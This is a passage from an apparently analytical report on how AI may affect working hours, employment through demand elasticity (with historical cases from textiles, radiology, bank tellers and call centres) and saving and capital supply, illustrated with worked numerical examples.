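An increase of 3.75 hours is more than a tenth of the 35 hours that the average respondent worked. That is surprisingly large for 2023, when few firms had adopted the tools, and several times the largest effect consistent with the Danish records. The data cover only about a year after ChatGPT's release, and Jiang and colleagues measured exposure to AI, not use of it. Office work was also still settling down after the pandemic, which may have changed hours in the same occupations. The twenty-year result is less open to that objection, but most of it concerns older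 kinds of AI.

An eight-month study of a 200-person American technology company, described by Counts of the University of California, Berkeley, makes the direction more believable. Employees with generative AI took on a wider range of tasks and spread their work over more of the day, often without anyone asking them to. Technology workers who enjoy new tools may not be typical, and Jiang and colleagues left the technology sector out of their main results.

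None of this shows how people would behave if AI made them much richer. The Danish users' earnings didn't rise, so there was no income effect to observe. At an elasticity of −0.2, wages would have to rise by 10 per cent before hours fell by 2 per cent, the smallest fall the Danish study could reliably detect. The Korean survey shows that some workers will take free time at work when they don't lose pay for it, but a shorter week usually means lower wages. The long-run record is a better guide to the effect of higher income, even though it comes from economies growing by about 2 per cent a year.

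### Chosen leisure and lost work

Total hours can fall because people want more time off or because employers want less work, and the total alone doesn't show which. Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, and AI raises the wage to $26 while total hours fall by 5 per cent. If everyone chooses a 38-hour week, each person earns $988, up from $800. If employers instead dismiss five people, the other 95 earn $1,040 each and the five earn nothing. Total hours are 3,800 and the wage bill is $98,800 in both cases.

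Keynes's essay contains both kinds of fall in hours. He expected "technological unemployment", as people found ways of saving labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he thought this would be a temporary difficulty on the way to leisure for everyone. The fifteen-hour week was partly a way of sharing work, so that a shortage of work would give everybody free time instead of leaving a few people unemployed. Whether work is shared in this way depends on contracts and laws as well as on what people want.

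Working hours can fall for reasons other than prosperity. In the recession after the financial crisis of 2007–09, the average American working week dropped to 37.9 hours, the lowest on record. Friedman attributes this to more people working part-time because they couldn't find full-time jobs, and by 2012 the average had recovered to 38.5. Retirement is harder to classify, because a 58-year-old who loses a job, searches for a year and gives up is counted as having left the labour force, just like someone who retired early on the proceeds of AI shares.

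Wages help to show whether a fall in hours comes from workers or employers. Hourly pay tends to rise when workers want fewer hours, because employers have to compete for them, and to stagnate or fall when employers want fewer hours. Surveys that ask part-time workers whether they want more hours also help, as does the age of the people who stop working. When workers choose shorter hours, the feedback is damping, because they stop cutting their hours when their incomes stop growing. A fall in hours that starts with employers can lead to further falls, because people who lose their jobs have less to spend, and others can lose their jobs as a result.

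## Demand for what workers produce

If AI lets one person do the work of two, an employer can keep half the staff or sell twice as much. The outcome depends largely on how much more of the product buyers want once it is cheaper. Most of the forecasts in the audit leave out this response, even though its strength determines whether faster progress in AI speeds up job losses or job creation in an industry.

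### From productivity to jobs

Suppose that the only cost of preparing a tax return is the preparer's time, and that competition keeps the price equal to this cost. New software then lets each preparer finish *A* times as many returns. If wages stay the same, the price falls to 1/*A* of what it was. Let *e* be the price elasticity of demand without its minus sign, so that customers buy *A*^*e* times as many returns. Each preparer now completes *A* times as many, so employment changes as follows:

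jobs after/jobs before = *A*^*e*/*A* = *A*^(*e*−1)

If output per worker doubles and *e* is 0.5, sales rise by only 41 per cent and jobs fall by 29 per cent. If *e* is 1.5, sales nearly triple and jobs rise by 41 per cent. If *e* is 1, sales double and the number of jobs stays the same.

Most firms have other costs too, such as rent, materials and equipment. If labour is a share *s* of the cost, and each unit of output still needs the same amount of everything else, a 1 per cent rise in output per worker lowers the price by only *s* per cent. Sales then rise by *s* × *e* per cent, so jobs grow only if *s* × *e* is above 1. If labour is half the cost, the elasticity has to be above 2. The condition becomes harder to meet as workers become more productive, because labour's share of the cost shrinks. The table shows how many jobs remain out of 100.

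| Output per worker | Labour is the whole cost, *e* = 0.5 | Labour is the whole cost, *e* = 1.5 | Labour is half the cost, *e* = 1.5 | Labour is half the cost, *e* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 71 | 141 | 77 | 119 |
| Rises fourfold | 50 | 200 | 51 | 102 |
| Rises tenfold | 32 | 316 | 25 | 60 |

In the last column, the same technology first adds jobs and then removes them, although buyers' tastes never change.

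For elastic demand to protect jobs, the price also has to fall enough. If output per worker doubles but sellers cut the price by only 29 per cent instead of half, an elasticity of 1.5 raises sales by 68 per cent and jobs fall by 16 per cent. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* that prices may not fall much in legal work. If both sides in a lawsuit can afford to file more documents, each has more to answer and the client's bill may not shrink. Lawyers would then keep their jobs because each lawsuit took more work, not because cheaper services had attracted new clients.

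### Cloth, steel and cars

The best historical evidence on demand and jobs comes from James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, who assembled two centuries of data on the American cotton cloth, steel and motor vehicle industries. In all three, employment grew for decades while output per worker rose fast, then shrank while output per worker kept rising. Output per hour in cotton mills rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills needed more workers. Between 1958 and 2011, the number of production workers fell from over 300,000 to 16,000 in broadwoven textile mills and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steelworks.

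In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) attributes the reversal to a fall in the elasticity of demand. He roughly estimates that it fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton, from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel, and from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007 for cars.

He explains the fall with an idea that the French engineer Jules Dupuit published in 1844. People put a product to many uses and value some more than others. A first set of clothes is worth buying even when cloth is very expensive, but curtains are worth buying only when it is cheap. A price cut therefore adds many uses when cloth is expensive but few when it is cheap, because people then already have nearly all the cloth they want.

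Suppose, for example, that the values of the different uses follow an exponential distribution, one of several for which Bessen proves that the pattern holds. If *p* is the price divided by the average value of a use, the share of uses that people can afford is e^(−*p*), where e is about 2.718, and the elasticity is *p*. In the table, the product starts out very expensive, and output per worker doubles six times.

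| Doublings of output per worker | Elasticity | Share of uses that people can afford | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2% | 100 |
| 1 | 2 | 14% | 369 |
| 2 | 1 | 37% | 502 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 61% | 414 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78% | 266 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 88% | 151 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 94% | 80 |

Each step is the same technical improvement, yet employment rises fivefold and then falls below where it started. A forecaster who extended the trend from the first two doublings would have predicted millions of jobs that never appeared. One who applied the trend from the last three to a new industry would have failed to predict its rapid growth in jobs. In 1900, anyone who had watched the cotton mills could reasonably have concluded that better machines create jobs. By 1980, an observer of the same industry could have concluded the opposite, even though better machines had greatly increased employment in car factories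 after Henry Ford introduced the assembly line in 1913.

Bessen's equations account for at least 98 per cent of the historical variation in demand per person. But he fitted them after demand had levelled off, an advantage that Pearl and Reed did not have with their population curve. A forecaster in 1850 could have known that demand for cloth would eventually stop growing, but not that textile jobs would peak in the next century. The employment figures also depart from Bessen's curve where imports took sales from American mills, after 1995 in textiles and after 1982 in steel.

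### The Jevons paradox

In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient use of coal had raised total coal consumption. This *Jevons paradox* occurs when the elasticity is above 1, as with the driver who buys more fuel after getting a more efficient engine. In *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, Chang (2026) applies it to lawyers, arguing that AI will lower the cost of legal services, bring in new work and enlarge the profession. Bessen gives a small precedent in paralegals, who had done much of the searching of legal documents for evidence and whose numbers rose after software began doing it.

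Unlike coal, workers can compete with machines for their own jobs. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), the Jevons paradox can raise employment in an occupation only if demand for the whole service is elastic and technology is a poor substitute for the human part of the work.

People in the AI industry often mean something else by the paradox. When Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked it in 2025, he was predicting that use of AI would soar as it became cheaper. Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Will Neural Scaling Laws Activate Jevons' Paradox in AI Labor Markets?*, call this use of the idea a possible sleight of hand, because soaring use of AI is compatible with AI replacing people. In their model, buyers choose between human work and AI work. If buyers value both equally, AI's share of spending is

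1/(1 + *p*^(σ−1))

where *p* is the price of AI relative to human work, and σ is the ease with which buyers can substitute one for the other. Suppose AI's price falls to a tenth of the human price. If σ is 0.5, AI takes 24 per cent of spending, less than the half it would get at equal prices. If σ is 2, it takes 91 per cent. AI use increases in both cases, but only in the first does most of the money still go to people.

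A simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) treats AI systems as applicants who compete with people for vacancies. At a demand elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, although the simple formula predicts more jobs. Firms cut employment more by not hiring than by dismissing people. At elasticities of 4 and 8, firms expand enough to absorb the AI applicants, and unemployment rises by only 0.7 and 0.3 points. AI does about a third of the work either way. In this simulation, very elastic demand protects human jobs but does not add to them, because AI can fill the new positions too. The labour market is artificial, but the simulation covers a case that Bessen's model excludes by assuming that technology helps workers instead of replacing them.

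### What people still have to do

Partial automation can greatly increase what a worker produces. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, explains why in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, using a model that Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb built on Michael Kremer's earlier O-ring theory, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. The model describes jobs in which every task must go well, so a worker's output is the quality of each task multiplied together.

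Suppose a worker has a job of four tasks, spends a quarter of the day on each, and does each at a quality of 1. Output is the product of the four qualities, so it is also 1. If a machine takes over one task at the same quality, the worker can spend a third of the day on each of the other three. Their quality rises to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33 × 1.33 × 1.33, or 2.37. Ignoring the cost of the machine, the job formula then gives 54 per cent more jobs if the elasticity of demand is 1.5 and 35 per cent fewer if it is 0.5. Even a machine with a quality of 0.5 would raise output to 1.19.

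If machines do all four tasks, however, no jobs remain, however elastic demand is. Imas therefore worries more about occupations with few tasks than about those with high exposure scores. Three million Americans drive trucks, and for many of them driving is nearly the whole job. A firm that automates it saves the entire wage, which gives it a strong reason to try. A management consultant does research, analysis, presentations and client meetings, so a firm that automates one of these still has to pay the consultant.

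Radiologists are the best-known test of these ideas. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose work underlies modern AI, said in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten (quoted in Smith 2025, *Why do we still have so many radiologists?*). Instead, the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent in ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026). Their average income reached $520,000 in 2025, 48 per cent more than in 2015, and hospitals had trouble filling vacancies. Official forecasters expect employment in radiology to grow by 5 per cent between 2024 and 2034, against 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*. Hinton has since said that he meant only image analysis.

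Part of the explanation has nothing to do with AI or cheaper scans. Americans are getting older and cancer rates are rising, so doctors order more scans than the existing radiologists can read, as Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) describes.

AI also took over less of the work than Hinton expected. Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, in Works in Progress, describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists in 2017. But each program typically answered one question about one kind of image, and its accuracy could drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital other than the one that supplied its training data. American regulators set a much higher standard for software that works without a doctor, and malpractice insurers often refused to cover it. In a study of three hospitals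 in 2012, radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images. A reader of the article objected that this figure is too low for a typical radiologist, because the study counted time spent on teaching and meals and included doctors who operate on patients.

When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, scans became quicker and hospitals used more of them, but this evidence predates modern AI. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent, and hospitals laid off no radiologists as a result of the switch. Reading 60 per cent more scans takes 26 per cent more time if productivity rises by 27 per cent, but 19 per cent less time if it rises by 98 per cent.

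This growth does not show that radiologists would keep their jobs if AI did all the image reading. Suppose it did, freeing 36 per cent of their time, and that their pay makes up a fifth of the cost of a scan. The cost would fall by about 7 per cent, but hospitals would have to do 56 per cent more scans to keep all their radiologists. Lower prices alone would bring in that many only if the price elasticity of demand were about 6, so shorter waits would have to attract most of the extra scans. Radiologists' use of AI has so far been too limited to provide much of a test. One estimate from 2024 found that 48 per cent of them used it at all, and in a 2025 survey only 19 per cent of those trying it reported a high degree of success. The survival of radiologists' jobs shows mainly that AI had not taken over their work. Gans, who heard Hinton's remarks in 2016, found his prediction about image reading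 compelling but thought his advice about training did not obviously follow.

### Bank tellers and call centres

Cash machines are the usual example of a technology that was expected to eliminate an occupation and didn't. Adi Gaskell, a writer on work, repeats the familiar account that the number of bank tellers rose because demand for them was elastic. In American cities, the average branch needed about 20 tellers in 1988 and about 13 in 2004, but banks opened 43 per cent more urban branches, which nearly offset the decline in tellers per branch. They did so partly because cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, and partly because legislators had relaxed the rules on where banks could open them.

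The usual account leaves out the later fall in teller jobs, after customers started banking on their computers and phones. The United States had about 550,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 by the early 2020s. Cash machines had replaced one of the teller's tasks and left the branch in place, while phones removed much of the reason to visit a branch. Anyone who used tellers in 2005 to show that automation doesn't eliminate jobs was extending a trend that ended a few years later.

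Call centres may have reached that point. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in October 2026, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment tracked other office employment until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office employment kept growing.

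Demand for call center work is probably inelastic. People call a company because something has gone wrong, and they won't call twice as often just because the company can answer more cheaply. *Where will call center workers go* describes a fixed number of calls, which people answer for $2 to $10 each and AI could answer for pennies. It gives three reasons why employment had not collapsed: the technology was not yet good enough, customers strongly preferred to talk to people, and some companies had dismissed their staff and then rehired them. But the company pays for the call, and it may care less about customers' preference than they do.

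The main counterexample is the Philippines, whose outsourcing industry kept growing even though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, forecast that customer support jobs would be "totally gone" (Sellers, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, 2026). The industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 (The Straits Times, *AI was supposed to kill this industry*, 2026). Some economists see this as an example of the Jevons paradox. Emma Harrington, of the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labour across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. An early translation tool raised exports through eBay by 17.5 per cent.

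That mechanism can move jobs to the Philippines without increasing the total number. If AI makes it easier for a company in Ohio to use agents abroad, employment rises in the Philippines and falls by as much or more in Ohio. The global decline and its start in rich countries fit this explanation, though the Philippine figures also include much besides telephone work.

Employers can shrink their customer service workforce without dismissing many people. According to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026), the number of American customer service representatives fell from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000 now, or nearly 4 per cent. Between 30 and 45 per cent of contact-centre staff leave each year. A firm with 35 per cent turnover that replaces nine out of ten leavers loses 3.5 per cent of its staff a year, and a forecaster who counts only layoffs will miss this decline.

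### Software developers and young workers

Demand for software seems more likely to be elastic. Like the families who could not yet afford curtains, many small firms run on spreadsheets because a program written for them would cost too much. But when software becomes very cheap to make, customers may ask an AI system for it directly, and developers would then not get the extra work.

So far, employment trends in jobs exposed to AI have differed by age. By July 2025, the number of American software developers aged 22 to 25 was nearly 20 per cent below its late-2022 peak, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no such fall among experienced workers in exposed jobs. In August 2026, Goldman Sachs reported slower job growth since late 2022 in the industries most exposed to AI, especially call centres and software (이, 2026, *"신입사원·콜센터가 위험하다"···AI가 바꾼 선진국 고용 지형도*). The slowdown was clearest in Germany,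 Australia and the United States.

The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of Americans. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data up to June 2026 and finds no economy-wide loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. The researchers' earlier estimate was 13 per cent, and the gap has widened steadily.

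This is a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many jobs AI removed. Suppose 100 young people work in exposed occupations and 100 in others, and ten who would have become programmers become electricians instead. The exposed group is now 18 per cent smaller than the other, at 90 against 110, but nobody is out of work. Some of the measured gap may therefore be movement into other jobs, which would also fit the absence of any overall loss of jobs.

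The gap may also have causes other than AI. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology firms had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) that higher rates affected overall employment but don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more in exposed jobs. Jed Kolko, a former US official responsible for economic statistics, is more doubtful of AI's role. In EconoFact's *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026), he notes that several of the effects began before ChatGPT, that exposed occupations also differ from others in how much people work from home, and that most studies find no meaningful difference between exposed and unexposed jobs. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), a review by the International Center for Law & Economics, concludes that there has been little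 job loss overall and that the effects are concentrated among beginners in highly exposed occupations.

A gap that keeps widening for another year, long after interest rates rose, is harder to attribute to them, but remote work and weak hiring in technology could still account for part of it. The age pattern is consistent with the O-ring account. Beginners tend to do the well-defined tasks that AI handles best, while experienced developers decide what to build and check whether it works. A firm may need more experienced developers and fewer beginners, even if it sells more software.

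### Other places for spending and workers to go

Even where an industry loses jobs, its customers spend the money they save elsewhere. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers who each cost $1, 40 provide services that AI can speed up and 60 do everything else. If AI halves the price of those services and the elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy 41 per cent more of them but spend only $28 instead of $40. They spend the other $12 on restaurants, care or house repairs, so 12 workers change industry and total employment stays at 100.

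William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. Work shifts towards the jobs that machines improve slowest, which is one reason rich countries employ more nurses than weavers. But the example assumes that wages are the only cost. If half of the $28 is spent on renting AI systems, only 14 people still work in the cheaper services, and total employment depends on whether the owners of AI spend their $14 on other people's labour.

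Companies that adopt AI may also grow and hire in other occupations. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured exposure to AI across American firms from 2010 to 2023 and found that demand for labour fell in the more exposed tasks. Overall employment changed little, because firms that used AI became more productive and needed more staff for other work. Most of that period came before generative AI, so the findings may be a poor guide to the effects of systems that can do many tasks at once.

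Most Americans now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to census research cited in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026). This is strong evidence that technology creates work as well as destroying it, but the process was slow. Spread evenly over 80 years, the change amounts to roughly 1 per cent of jobs a year being replaced by new kinds. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, cognitive occupations lose the equivalent of 3 or 4 per cent of all American jobs a year. Local labour markets also adjusted badly to industrial robots. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* cites Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's estimate that each extra robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 per cent.

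Displaced workers do not necessarily move into new or growing jobs. Revelio Labs followed call-centre workers in middle-income countries who changed occupation. Only 10.8 per cent went into technical support, customer success, software or data, where median pay rose by 7 to 13 per cent. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, which usually paid less and which AI can also affect. A model that assumes displaced workers immediately earn the going wage elsewhere leaves out these pay losses.

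The tasks AI takes over also determine who can do the remaining work. Autor and Thompson (2026) call this the expertise framework in *Beyond Job Displacement*. If machines do the simple parts of a job, the rest requires more skill, so it pays better but fewer people qualify. If machines do the expert parts, more people can do the job and its pay falls. Employment and wages can therefore move in opposite directions, so a forecast of one is a poor guide to the other.

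### Measuring the elasticity

The job formula requires an elasticity for each affected service, and economists have few good estimates. Korinek and colleagues in effect use a single elasticity of about 0.5 for the whole economy. If the elasticity is above 1 in some occupations, employment there could rise instead of falling as they forecast.

The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) measures demand directly, but for AI rather than human services. It compares how often businesses used the Claude model for different tasks. After adjustment for the characteristics of each task, businesses used Claude 0.29 per cent less for tasks that cost 1 per cent more. If demand for a service responded that weakly to price, doubling output per worker would remove 39 per cent of its jobs. Anthropic's researchers call the estimate preliminary, and because it compares tasks at one time, it misses new uses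 that appear only after prices have been low for years. Narayanan and Pace give the example of electricity, which people first bought mainly for lighting.

The imaging figures allow another crude estimate. When hospitals went digital, the median wait for an emergency X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. If that halving caused the whole 60 per cent rise in scans, the elasticity of demand with respect to waiting time was about 0.7. The true figure is probably lower, since better scanners and new medical uses also raised demand. The figures for waits and scans also come from different sets of hospitals.

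Imas has called for a "Manhattan Project" to collect economic data in real time, according to The Argument. Better data would help, but the Lucas critique applies to shoppers too, so estimates of demand elasticity would still go out of date quickly. In Bessen's model, elasticity falls with every price cut, so an estimate that is accurate in 2026 may be too high by 2030.

### The case against relying on demand

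Over two centuries, demand mostly protected jobs across the economy as a whole, which supports the view that it will continue to do so. Bessen compared the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census with those of 2010 and found that only one, elevator operator, had disappeared largely because of automation. His reasoning about demand holds only while people still do part of each job, and in 2019 he applied it only to the next ten or twenty years, partly because AI might later replace many occupations entirely.

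The record since then is mixed at best. Finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services normally add jobs steadily outside recessions, but Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports that they cut jobs on net over three years of solid growth. Productivity rose in these sectors, which could have lowered prices and raised demand. Still, demand was not strong enough to keep employment from falling. Perhaps prices didn't fall, buyers will take longer to respond, or firms were correcting the excessive hiring of 2021.

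Warnings may also come too late to help. In the O-ring model, each task that AI takes over can make the worker more valuable until AI takes the last one. A reader of Imas's article pointed out that firms would have little reason to automate such a job until only one task was left, so employment could rise for years and then end abruptly. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington research organisation, adds that firms may adopt a whole package of tools at once, because automating one task changes what they gain from automating another. If so, rising pay and employment are weak evidence that an occupation is safe.

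Economists disagree about AI's total effect on jobs. The Wall Street Journal asked a panel whether AI would lead to fewer jobs, and Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, reports that five said it would, eight expected no change and two expected more jobs. He was one of the five, mainly because he thinks people made rich by AI will choose not to work. The elasticity of hours measures this response, which has little to do with whether buyers want what people produce.

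Speed is a further problem, because an industry can add jobs for a while as demand grows and then shed them. In the nineteenth-century cotton industry, output per hour grew by about 3 per cent a year, doubling every 23 years. At that pace, the industry in the table of doublings would add jobs for 47 years and take 141 years to complete all six doublings. If AI doubled output per worker every three years, jobs would peak after six years and fall below their starting level within eighteen. Someone who joined the industry at 22, while it was growing fast, would see most of its jobs disappear before turning 40.

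## Saving, spending and the supply of capital

A firm has to pay for a machine before the machine saves labour. Across an economy, the money comes from income that people choose not to spend. AI could raise the demand for that money very quickly, and the growth that follows depends on how savers respond to higher returns and to changes in their incomes.

### From wages to machines

Suppose an office pays its clerks $100,000 a year and AI can do their work for $64,000. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, capital costs its user 11.5 per cent of its value a year, which covers a 6.5 per cent return for the owner and 5 per cent for wear and tear. At that rate, $64,000 a year rents about $557,000 worth of equipment, so investors must provide more than half a million dollars to replace $100,000 of annual wages. The model treats chips and buildings alike, although chips lose value much faster.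 If the equipment lost a quarter of its value each year, $64,000 would rent only about $203,000 worth, but the owner would have to spend $51,000 a year on replacements.

If many offices do this at once, they compete for savings and the return to capital rises. A higher return makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets people reach a goal with less saving. Someone who wants $100,000 in 30 years must save about $2,100 a year at a return of 3 per cent, but only about $1,500 at 5 per cent. AI will also change who receives income, and if income moves from people who save a lot to people who save little, total saving can fall just when firms need more of it.

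### Capital on a fixed schedule

Korinek and colleagues leave households' saving decisions out of their model. They assume the capital stock rises 3 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in the cost of using capital, an elasticity of 3. They adapted this rule from a 2022 model by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Pascual Restrepo, in which households hold more wealth in the long run when the return on it is higher.

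In the simplest textbook model, one family lives for ever and keeps saving as long as the return exceeds its impatience. Its saving always brings the return back to the same level, so in the long run investors will supply any amount of capital at that level. In Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's model, fortunes eventually come to an end, so a higher return lets each one grow larger first but total wealth stays finite. One extra percentage point of return multiplies the capital stock by about 1.65. This is a generous figure, since much of the evidence suggests a weaker response, and the model economy takes decades to reach the higher capital stock. Korinek and colleagues therefore halved the elasticity, so that an extra point of return raises the capital stock by a little over a quarter.

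The elasticity also determines how workers and owners share the gain. In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by about 3.2 per cent. Labour receives 60 per cent of income and capital 40 per cent, so approximately

3.2 = 0.6 × (rise in wages) + 0.4 × (rise in the cost of capital)

If capital becomes 4.5 per cent more expensive, its owners receive 1.8 of the 3.2 points and wages rise by about 2.3 per cent. If investors supplied any amount at the old return, wages would rise by about 5.3 per cent. The table gives the model's exact results for 2030 at four elasticities. The column for an elasticity of 6 matches Moll, Rachel and Restrepo's long-run schedule.

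| Elasticity of capital supply | 1 | 3 | 6 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substantial scenario** | | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +6.4% | +8.3% | +9.1% | +10.0% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | −1.6% | +2.1% | +3.7% | +5.6% |
| Return to capital | 7.6% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 6.5% |
| **Extreme scenario** | | | | |
| Capital stock, compared with no AI | +33.5% | +56.3% | +67.1% | +82.2% |
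| Average wage, compared with no AI | −9.2% | +9.7% | +18.3% | +30.1% |
| Return to capital | 10.3% | 8.3% | 7.5% | 6.5% |

A forecaster who misjudged savers' response could still be roughly right about output in the substantial scenario but wrong about whether wages rise or fall. Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula puts the turning point for wages in that scenario at an elasticity of about 1.3. The turning point is higher when AI saves little on each task, because firms then spend nearly as much on machines as they used to pay in wages, which leaves little gain to share. In one such case, Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's task gains with an elasticity of 1, nine tenths of AI's work done without a worker, and no new tasks. GDP rises by 7.2 per cent, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3 per cent of GDP. Restoring the incomes of cognitive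 workers would take 84 per cent of the gain.

### A planner who invests for everyone

In *GATE*, by contrast, saving is a choice. The imaginary planner divides output between consumption now and four kinds of investment: chips, research on chips, research on software, and other capital. Expanding fast costs extra. Adding an amount *I* to a stock of ordinary capital *K* costs

*I* + *aI*²/(2*K*)

where *a* sets how much haste costs. If *a* is 10 and *K* is 100, adding 5 costs 6.25, but adding 20 costs 40. The planner therefore has a reason to spread investment over several years.

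Even with these costs, the planner puts $25 trillion into AI in 2025, nearly as much as total investment worldwide. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. AI that could do all their work would capture much of that every year, so it is worth spending a great deal to have it sooner.

Potlogea and Ho tested two reasons for caution. Assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research barely changed the result. Adding a 50 per cent chance that AI could never automate more than 30 per cent of tasks cut the planner's investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output. For comparison, a Reuters columnist cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that firms will invest $7.6 trillion in AI over five years, or about $1.5 trillion a year.

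Potlogea and Ho take the gap as modest evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They also say that investors may fear new taxes and regulations, or may have noticed something that the model gets wrong. An error in the model seems at least as likely as underinvestment, since the default settings also produce growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI itself warns that GATE's numbers are much less reliable than its qualitative results. The model's planner also acts for one average household, so the model leaves out people who lose their wages and stop saving.

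### Young savers and old spenders

Benzell and colleagues use an *overlapping-generations* model, in which people save while they work and spend their savings in retirement. As populations age, there are more retirees with wealth for each worker, so capital becomes plentiful and its return falls from 5.9 per cent in 2017 to 1.6 per cent in 2100. On their fastest path of automation, the return in 2100 is instead 6.1 per cent. An ageing world could supply the capital for extensive automation at about the return investors earned in 2017.

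Other economists expect returns to rise even without AI. According to the newsletter Silicon Continent, Adrien Auclert and colleagues estimate that ageing, inequality and slow growth raised the assets Americans wanted to hold by 415 per cent of GDP between 1950 and 2024, while the supply of assets rose by only 31 per cent. That fits the long fall in interest rates, but Auclert and colleagues expect the return to be higher in 2100 than now. Benzell and colleagues object that this work compares long-run resting points, although an economy can take decades to get halfway to one, and that it treats the United States as only partly open to foreign capital. They accept that pensions could weaken their own result, because much higher payroll taxes would leave young people with less to save.

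In the same kind of model, saving can also fall when AI raises output. Suppose that output is 100, workers receive 60 of it and save a fifth of that, and retired owners spend everything they have. Capital lasts one generation, so each generation works with the 12 that the previous one saved. Now AI raises output to 108 but cuts labour's share to half. Workers receive 54 and save 10.8, which leaves the next generation with a tenth less capital. If output varies with the square root of capital, it falls to 102, then to 100, and eventually settles at 97, below where it started. If owners had always saved a fifth of their income too, the same technology would have raised output from 100 to about 117 in the long run.

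*Robots Are Us*, an earlier paper by Benzell and other colleagues, gives a fuller version, in which programmers write software that lasts longer and longer until their old code leaves little for new programmers to do. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Alex Imas reports that when people in the model save a fifth of their income, national income first rises by 7.8 per cent, then ends 4.2 per cent below its starting point, with 65 per cent less capital and 25 per cent lower wages. When they save 85 per cent, they end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments and pension funds would have plenty of time to respond to a shortage of capital.

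### When too few people buy

Imas also examines the opposite danger, that people will save too much. On an imaginary island, 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner wants 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. Once machines do all the work, the workers earn nothing, so they buy nothing. The owners still want only 200 items a day, although the machines could produce 10,000.

Imas's model for a whole economy assumes that firms produce only what people will buy. Some spending, the baseline, happens whatever people earn, and the rest depends on income:

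output = baseline/(1 − share of each extra dollar that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners spend 20. If workers receive 60 per cent of income, the average is 62 cents, and baseline spending of 38, which does not depend on income, gives an output of 38/0.38 = 100. If AI cuts labour's share to 5 per cent, the average falls to 23.5 cents. Goods become 30 per cent cheaper, but people already have nearly as much as they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output is then 40/0.765, or about 52, even though the economy could produce far more than before.

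The result depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 40, output falls below 100 once labour's share drops below 57 per cent. If cheaper goods and new products raised the baseline to 57, labour's share would have to drop below 33 per cent before output fell below 100, and with a baseline of 80 it could not fall that far. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share is 45 per cent. With that share and a baseline of 40, Imas's formula makes output 17 per cent lower, whereas the model of Korinek and colleagues makes it 32 per cent higher.

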